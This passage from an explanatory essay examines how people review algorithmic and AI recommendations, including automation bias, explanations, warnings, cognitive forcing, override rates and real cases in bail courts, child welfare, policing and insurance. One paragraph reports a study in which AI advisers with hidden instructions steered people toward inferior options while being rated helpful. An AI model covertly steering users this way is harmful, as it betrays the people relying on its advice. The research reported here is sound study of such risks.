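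Adopting a colleague's argument is also a normal part of expert work. The agent argued honestly. The analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, so they were paying attention. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, advises anyone who delegates data analysis to an agent to understand which methods it used. Most of the analysts did well by that standard.

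On 39% of the choices, however, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, so many analysts heard only one side of the argument. Most would apparently have accepted the opposite conclusion if the coin had landed the other way. They may have found the argument good, but they had not compared it with the case for the other option.

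When two methods are equally defensible, an expert can save time by letting the agent pick one, without losing accuracy. This defends the analysts only where the choice has little effect on the outcome. In the trial, the choices could move the estimate across the board's threshold, so whoever made them largely decided whether farmers would keep the service. An officer might also consider two ways of averaging earnings equally sound, although only one leaves the claimant able to pay the rent.

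A further experiment could vary the quality of the agent's case to test whether people are persuaded by it or simply defer to the agent. If they weigh arguments, a weak argument should sway them less than a strong one, and a recommendation with no argument should sway them least. If they simply defer, all three should sway them about equally. This comparison is not possible with the trial's data because every analyst had an agent that argued its case.

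Even real persuasion can lead people to worse options. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had AI advisers help 233 people with everyday financial and emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. They raised the odds that people would prefer that option by roughly five to eight times, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called the adviser with only the hidden instruction helpful, and 79% said the same of one that also used established influence tactics. The researchers had designed one option to be best, so this was closer to a test with a right answer. These advisers also promoted inferior options, whereas the coin-flip agent argued honestly for defensible ones.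 Still, the experiment suggests that a user's satisfaction is not good evidence of independent judgment.

Closer examination is possible, but it can reduce how much work gets done. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describes 20 professionals who used an AI agent to work on a data-science test from a company's hiring process while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, and they finished less of the test. An agency that counts how many files each officer closes would discourage officers from working as these experts did.

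The two explanations have different consequences for a reviewer. An officer persuaded by the software can explain the decision to the claimant, respond to objections and take responsibility for it. That officer needs to hear the case for the other option to judge more independently. An officer who just went along can offer only the software's reasons, and would probably struggle if the claimant asked about something the software had not covered. That officer may need more time, or a reason to care about the answer, before further arguments would help.

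Under either explanation, the officer's agreement is not a second opinion, because the same source supplied both the recommendation and the reasons for accepting it. The written reasons in the file would look the same whether the officer had weighed them or copied them. Independence depends on whether the officer would have decided differently if the software had favoured the other option. The trial's results allow a rough estimate of this for its analysts. Suppose 100 of them face a choice, the agent has equal influence in both directions, and nobody opposes it out of contrariness. Then 86 would choose the agent's option. Of those, 14 would have chosen it even if the agent had argued for the alternative, and 72 would have chosen the alternative.

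## Experiments on explanations, warnings and other aids to review

Officers who know more about a recommendation might judge it more independently, and Article 14 of the AI Act is based partly on this hope. Researchers have tested several ways of giving reviewers more information, but most have helped less than their designers expected.

### What an explanation shows

If the benefits software recommends suspending a claim, an explanation might list the facts that raised the fraud score and how much each one added, such as 30 points for an unexplained deposit. For text or images, the software can highlight the words or areas that most influenced its answer. It can also show similar past claims and how they turned out. A language model can write its reasons in sentences.

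Developers expect all of these to help the officer notice poor reasons and distrust the recommendation, or accept it with more confidence when the reasons are good. In signal detection theory, this means the explanation should raise the officer's sensitivity (d′). That can happen only if the officer examines the reasons and those for wrong answers look worse than those for right ones. The stated reasons may also differ from what produced the output.

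### Beer reviews and apartment prices

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations help, but most used an AI system that was much more accurate than the participants. Anything that made people agree with such a system would raise their scores, even if they understood nothing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT).

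On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was scored 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation, with the most influential words highlighted, scored 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

The averages for the beer reviews and LSAT questions combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence, perhaps because most people could recognise those mistakes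 without help.

Poor explanations were not the main problem. For some participants, a researcher rather than the AI chose the highlighted phrases, and this did not significantly improve their decisions. The researchers also wrote the LSAT explanations, including a plausible argument for each wrong answer in the same style as the arguments for the right ones. Participants had to find the flaw in a bad argument's logic to reject it, which is about as hard as answering the question.

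Understanding how a model works does not guarantee that people will notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some people saw only its prediction while others also saw the formula itself. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting its output, so they met Selbst and Barocas's standard for understanding a model. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than others did, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

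The researchers then included an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula, including this figure, corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The odd apartment was imaginary and had no true price, but people who saw the formula also made less accurate estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

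This probably happened because the formula gave people too much to look at. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the gap between the groups essentially disappeared. Similarly, an officer might know exactly how many points the software adds for an unexplained deposit and still overlook the letter showing that this deposit was a refund.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined results from nine papers in a meta-analysis of whether explanations improve decisions people make with AI. People did 0.59 standard deviations better with an AI that explained its answers than on their own, but only 0.07 better than people who saw the AI's answers without explanations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). A developer who compares software that explains its answers only with unaided staff could therefore credit the explanations with a benefit that comes from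 the answers.

Some explanations may still be useful despite the average. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. They also counted confidence scores as explanations, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect of explanations in their larger meta-analysis.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

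In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that many earlier explanations failed because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. Someone who must read a long argument to check an answer may reasonably accept the answer without reading it.

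In five experiments with 731 people, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. Checking whether a path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze.

The drawn path made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the largest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50. It had no clear effect in the small and medium mazes, where people could more easily find the exit themselves. Another group received the same path as a list of words such as "left, up, right", and they accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

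In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject an answer they know is wrong, but the setup is a poor model of real software. A program that can detect that its path crosses a wall could discard the path without asking anyone, so reviewers are needed for the errors that automatic checks cannot find.

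These experiments suggest that an aid improves review if it lets the reviewer check the answer against something other than the machine's own account, with less effort than working the answer out from scratch. The walls of the maze allow such a check, and a bank letter might too. This condition also fits the failures. The explanation "income inconsistent with declared circumstances" gives the officer nothing to check, but one that identifies a £900 deposit on 3 March and opens the bank's letter about it might let the officer reject the recommendation in a minute.

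Most official decisions are harder to verify than the solution to a maze, which must be right if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. No single document proves that a claim is fraudulent. An explanation can also be accurate but incomplete. If the software cites the deposit correctly but omits the letter, an officer could confirm every stated fact and still approve a wrong suspension.

### Explanations written by language models

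Language models make this problem more pressing because they can argue fluently for almost any answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that this fluency increases automation bias, but notes that the studies it identified did not test this directly.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment on medical diagnosis. Explanations written by a language model produced the largest improvement in laypeople's accuracy when the AI was right, about 13%, and the largest decline when it was wrong, about 21%. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations would raise laypeople's average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong in fewer than about 38% of cases (13 divided by 34). A patient using a good model might therefore benefit overall, but the explanations reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong, which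 is when a reviewer is needed.

Physicians in the same research, who could compare the AI's rationale with their own medical knowledge, stayed about as accurate even when it gave a convincing rationale for bad advice. Doctors are not generally immune, however, since errors planted in a language model's advice misled those in the Pakistani trial. The difficulty of a case may matter as much as the reader's profession, because a doctor who does not know the right diagnosis has little to compare the explanation with.

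Citations are a partial remedy. When a language model links each claim to a particular passage, the reader can check the passage quickly, like the path drawn on the maze. However, the dermatologists in Chanda's study mostly gave up their own right answers when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong one. A passage can be genuine and still not settle the question, so the reviewer may need to search for contrary evidence as well as read what the model cites.

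### The warnings in *Loomis*

An agency can warn reviewers about the software in general instead of explaining individual outputs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court chose this approach in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. According to the opinion, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS score, but neither he nor the trial judge could see how the software calculated it.

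The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using the score did not violate Loomis's right to due process, but it required future reports with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings. Judges must be warned, among other things, that the company keeps its method secret, that nobody had validated the tool on the state's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

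Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested whether such warnings change decisions. They showed 878 Americans with jury experience 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions on whether to grant bail. The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Putting the warnings in plain language, or adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate, made essentially no difference.

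The researchers then tried stronger measures. Giving participants feedback and paying them for right answers had a small effect that may have been due to chance. When the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, participants followed the advice less, but they departed from it more when it was closer to the truth.

A general warning applies equally to every score, so it doesn't help the reader find the wrong ones. Cabrera's warnings about bird photographs worked better because they named the woodpeckers that the machine confused, and participants could look at the bird again. The AI Act's requirement that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias is closer to the general warnings in *Loomis*.

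The experiment tested jurors' bail decisions, not judges' sentencing decisions, so it does not rule out that some judges have heeded a warning. Warnings might also promote fairness in ways the experiment did not measure. For example, a defence lawyer could cite one when asking the judge to disregard the score.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach is to change when the reviewer sees the output. Cognitive forcing covers measures that make people think about a case before they can accept a suggestion. In its best-known form, the reviewer records a decision first, then sees the machine's answer and may revise.

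*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggest a replacement. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, recommended a swap and explained why. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate, so an attentive participant could notice that the list left out something on the plate.

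Some participants saw all this immediately. Others saw the AI's suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows the share of meals for which participants picked the right ingredient to replace. It combines these three forms of forcing because their results did not differ significantly.

| Meals | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
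|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people who never saw the AI's advice still did much better on the meals it got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. That threshold is uncertain because the small difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing, like any measure that encourages people to disagree with the AI, helps less when the AI is accurate.

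Forcing people to judge before seeing the AI's answer did not help in a trial published in November 2026. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before classifying each recording. The other half classified it first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

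The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. They then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI alone. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people's own unassisted answers, whose accuracy stayed about the same throughout. In the last block, the group that decided first scored 52% and the other group 65%. Every AI answer in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these figures are also the percentages of AI errors that each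 group caught.

The 13-point gap is weak evidence that forcing people to decide first does harm. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27 points. The mismatched pictures may also have affected the two groups differently. The trial gives stronger reason to doubt that deciding first is a reliable safeguard, since doing so brought no overall improvement even when the AI's performance fell sharply.

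People who had decided first often gave up correct answers. They had some reason to, because they had heard that the AI was 96% accurate and got no feedback on their own answers. When the AI disagreed, they could replay the recording, but this only gave them the same evidence again. They became less confident in their first answers across the blocks, although those answers did not become less accurate. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system.

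In the meal experiment, by contrast, participants who doubted the AI could look for an ingredient it had missed. A first decision is most useful when the reviewer can then check which answer is right. It can also help by making people examine the case itself. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every apartment's price before introducing the formula, those who later saw how it worked corrected its large errors better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments.

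The answers people give before seeing the AI's could be more useful to their organisation than to them. Suppose doctors working alone classify 80% of heart sounds correctly, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Their first answers would match the AI's on 74% of recordings if the AI was 90% accurate, 50% if it was right half the time, and 20% if it was always wrong. A hospital that kept these answers could notice the drop in agreement and detect a failure that individual doctors had missed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to notice changes in an AI's accuracy.

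### Confidence scores, accountability and training

A confidence score can help a reviewer decide which answers to check, though it doesn't explain them. In Bansal's experiment, the 25 beer reviews on which the AI was least confident included seven of its eight mistakes, so someone with time to check only half the reviews would have done well to choose those. But the AI's original scores were a poor guide to its accuracy, and the researchers had to correct them before showing them to anyone. In the meal experiment, telling people when the AI was unsure worked no better than giving the explanation alone.

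Even with good confidence scores, reviewers still have to find the right answer themselves. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the evidence for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Confidence scores also don't help with errors the AI makes confidently.

Accountability gives people a reason to check. In a follow-up to their flight-simulation experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the effect of higher pay in the maze experiment. But accountability doesn't give people evidence they lack. A doctor who expects to answer for a diagnosis may listen to a recording five times and still not know whether to believe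 the AI.

There is little evidence on training, and the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had no untrained group for comparison. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, so experience on the job may not substitute for training. A benefits agency would probably gain more by teaching officers which documents can disprove a fraud flag, and where to find them, than by reminding officers that software makes mistakes.

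## Evidence from systems in use

Experimenters choose which recommendations will be wrong, so they can count how many errors a reviewer catches. An agency's records cover thousands of real decisions by people who may be held accountable for them, but the agency seldom knows which recommendations were wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for accidents and policy changes that reveal how people use a machine's output at work.

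### A glitch in Allegheny County

At Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, staff see a risk score before choosing which calls to investigate. The software, introduced in August 2016, used public records about the family to calculate a score from 1 to 20. If it scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, it marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline. The county later discovered that database errors had put false zeros into the calculation, so some scores had been too high or too low.

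*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the software should have shown. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. Among the families investigated, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Staff had evidently noticed real risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

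They could do this because they had heard the call and could open the records that the software had misread, where the correct entries were still visible. Many had also learned to screen calls before the software existed. The software gave them only a score, with no list of the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such a list might have exposed the glitch, but might also have led staff to believe that they did not need to open the records.

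The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Staff investigated 66% of calls marked mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake. But a reanalysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found only 41 calls with a mistaken mark, so the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points and the difference could be chance. The reanalysis also found hints of automation bias. Staff seemed more likely to investigate a call with a mistaken mark than a similar call without one, and these investigations seemed less likely to end in services. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

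The glitch also did not affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk in ways that staff could hear on the phone, so the study cannot show how often staff would notice an error in a typical call. It does show that staff were not simply following the displayed score, because they treated calls with the same displayed score differently. A miscalculated score does not necessarily mean a wrong decision. Even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction, and the county learned much less about the families it did not investigate.

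Staff also kept the software from widening a racial gap in investigations. After its introduction, they investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls, the same nine-point gap as before. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if the software had chosen the same number of calls by itself, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a fifteen-point gap. Nobody can say which gap was closer to the real difference in risk without knowing which children were in danger.

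### Judges with other goals

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a score that predicted whether people convicted of nonviolent felonies would reoffend, and recommending an alternative to jail or prison for those with low scores. Judges often departed from the scores because they also cared about something besides the risk of reoffending. The scores they departed from may have been right, unlike those that Allegheny's staff departed from.

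Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants whose risk scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative to jail or prison. These defendants were much alike except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified for an alternative were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the score influenced judges. But fewer than half of all defendants recommended for an alternative received one, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

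The state had hoped to incarcerate fewer people without increasing crime. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more, so youth raised the score considerably, whereas judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

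A judge who gives a high-risk 19-year-old a light sentence may understand the risk but think the defendant's age matters more. A researcher who counted only reoffending would record that sentence as a mistake. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the risk assessment would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Whether the judges' departures from it improved sentencing depends on how one weighs those two effects.

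Judges' discretion also had less defensible results. In the courts where the score had the most influence, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

### Recommendations as cover

A recommendation can change judges' decisions even when it adds no new information about the defendant. In Kentucky, court officers already had software that classed defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and could mention the result when they telephoned a judge about bail. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The software still calculated risk in the same way. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a short reason, such as "flight risk".

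*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Some judges had ignored the risk levels until the law made officers report them, so part of the shift in their decisions came from the prediction rather than the recommendation. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation made release without money bail 30% to 40% more common among defendants near the cut-off.

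Albright argues that the law reduced the personal consequences of a mistake for judges. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a bail judge's mistakes are visible only when a released defendant commits a crime or misses court, because nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved. After the law, a judge who released someone and turned out to be wrong could say that the legislature had recommended release. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit if judges had simply accepted the legislature's view of how much risk was tolerable.

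Other evidence also suggests that concern about blame affects how judges use algorithms. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet average sentences fell afterwards. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient from blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote. This increase disappeared soon after the vote, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

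The recommendations influenced bail decisions in Kentucky, but judges did not generally follow them. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, when it would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendation. Release is a broader measure than Albright's because it includes defendants who go home after paying money bail. Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. It is unclear from these figures whether the judges' departures made bail decisions more accurate.

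### When bail judges override

To measure that accuracy, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Software recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

A fair comparison has to allow for how strict each judge is. A judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct (missing court or being arrested again), but that doesn't make the judge good at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

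As in the Pennsylvania parole study, nobody could observe how the people who stayed locked up would have behaved if released. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every jailed defendant.

The researchers got round this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the behaviour of the defendants they released was close to what the whole group's would have been. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released the entire group, to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate if it had released everyone up to that score. They repeated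 the calculation for many scores to match the release rates of different judges.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen whom to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, which experimenters call synergy.

The better judges overrode the software about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of facts the software lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were much more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which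 another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

An agency could not keep only the best tenth of its judges, because the estimates for individuals are too imprecise to identify them. The judges also reviewed cases under poor conditions. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, usually without asking the defendant anything. The comparison is still fairer in one respect than it would be in Virginia. The law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could score them on the goal they were supposed to have, although some may have quietly pursued other goals.

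The results from the hotline and the bail court are compatible because the staff and the judges faced different situations. Allegheny's hotline staff were dealing with a broken calculation and could see the correct records, so their situation was closer than the judges' to Meehl's broken-leg case. The bail judges were mostly disagreeing with a formula that worked as intended, and they relied on impressions that usually carried little information.

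### What an override rate can show

Critics often rely on how seldom staff override the software, because most agencies have no glitch or court rota to study. From 2014, Poland's public employment service used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. The third group, about 30% of the total, got little help in practice. Clerks could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that they did so in just under one case in 100. Staff mostly lacked time to consider the decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if a change was later questioned.

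Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess how likely a woman who reports domestic violence is to be attacked again. Its score determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the score, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure and concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study, so it may no longer be accurate.

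A low override rate can occur with excellent review or with almost none. For example, two benefits offices could each handle 10,000 claims and override 100 recommendations, even if one reviewed the recommendations thoroughly and the other barely checked them.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 90 | 80 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 20 |
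| Total overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 1,940 |

Office A has good software and a catch rate of 90%, while Office B has poor software and a catch rate of 4%. To tell them apart, somebody has to investigate a sample of the recommendations officers accepted. A high override rate is no more informative by itself, since the bail judges overrode often and mostly made things worse.

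Override rates also miss the influence that people have on a system's inputs. Polish clerks had to record the answer to "What is the main obstacle to returning to the job market?" by choosing one of 22 options. A clerk who knew how the scoring worked could have chosen an option that steered someone towards a better group, and the statistics would not have shown an override.

The reasons officials rarely change scores are more informative than the rate itself. The Polish clerks lacked time and feared their supervisors, so they would probably have accepted many wrong scores. A text in the AI Incident Database reports that Spanish police officers raised scores even less often when they felt overworked. Danger to women presumably does not fall when the police are busy, so workload probably affected their reviews.

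Reviewing the deaths of women whom VioGén had assessed can mislead, although it seems to give stronger evidence that accepting the system's ratings was harmful. In a judicial review of 98 such killings, the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. (*AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives the figure as 55 of 247, apparently confusing the cases reviewed with all the killings since 2007.) If the system rates most women as low risk, many of those killed will have had low ratings even if it ranks women's risk fairly well. The review also cannot show what an officer could have known at the time.

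About 8% of the women whom Spain's system rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, later reported further harm. These figures leave out unreported violence, and they cannot be compared directly with those for high-risk women, because the police protect those women more. Spain reformed the system in 2025. According to Sanz Gallardo, the changes include removing the lowest category and requiring police interviews to cover each woman's circumstances.

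### Facial recognition in London

Facial recognition is useful to researchers because police officers can usually identify the people they stop. In trials in London, software compared the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist, and officers decided whether each match looked credible before stopping anyone. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray describe six of these deployments in their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).

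Of the 42 matches that could be analysed, officers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. Fourteen of the people they stopped were the wrong person, and eight were the right one.

The officers rejected more than a third of the matches, so they were not automatically approving whatever the system produced. But they greatly overestimated the accuracy of the rest. Even if all 16 rejected matches were wrong and all four people who disappeared were on the watchlist, the officers caught only 16 of 30 wrong matches, or 53%. The actual share may have been lower, because nobody checked the identity of the people in the rejected matches.

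Officers struggle to recognise false matches partly because the software selects people who look like somebody on the watchlist, and most people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. Fussey and Murray also observed that officers tended to presume a match called for action. Wrongly stopping a passer-by takes an officer only a few minutes, but an officer who lets a wanted person go may have to explain it. The software has improved since 2019 and the sample was small, so the proportions are a poor guide to current police work. Better software would not by itself make officers better at recognising the false matches that remain.

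### Detection without the machine

People need skill to check a machine, and they may lose that skill by relying on the machine, as Bainbridge warned. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths, and then used it for some examinations but not others.

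Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

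It is less certain that lost skill caused the fall. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than their rate before AI was introduced. AI usually increases detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed. The doctors were also busier. The study included 795 examinations from before AI was introduced and almost 1,400 from afterwards, counting those done with and without AI.

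Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may still have been able to find the growths but searched less carefully once they were used to a machine that pointed them out. That would matter just as much to a patient, though it would be easier to reverse. The study measured how often the doctors found an adenoma, not how many they missed, and it did not test whether they could correct the AI's errors.

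### An arrest, a bulk denial and a death

Unlike totals and averages, accounts of individual failures can show what went wrong during a review. But people write these accounts because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often such failures happen. Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Facial recognition software had matched a blurred image from the shop's camera to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. A security contractor who had watched the recording but had not seen the theft in person then picked Williams out of six photographs. Police held Williams for about 30 hours before releasing him, and prosecutors dropped the case.

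The detectives' main failure was in their reasoning. They took the contractor's choice as confirmation of the match, but the software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the recording. Anyone comparing the photographs with the recording was likely to pick the same face, so the two checks were prone to the same error. Lack of time does not explain the failure, because months passed between the match and the arrest. The detectives also had the authority to look for other evidence, such as where Williams had been that day, and the document reporting the match warned that the match was not grounds for an arrest. They may have had an incentive to close the case, but the public record does not establish how much that mattered. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest somebody solely because of a facial recognition match, or because of a photo line-up that directly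 follows one.

Doctors reviewing claims at the American health insurer Cigna had little chance to reason about them. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes a system that compared each treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the reviews would have taken about 100 hours in total, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes per claim.

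Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve claims and the training to judge them, but not the time. They also worked for a company that saved money on each denial and expected few patients to appeal. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account, saying that the system sped up payment for routine claims and that patients had already received the treatment. Nobody has published the share of denials that were wrong, and many may have been correct under the patients' policies. But a doctor cannot check this in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added no evidence that the denials were right.

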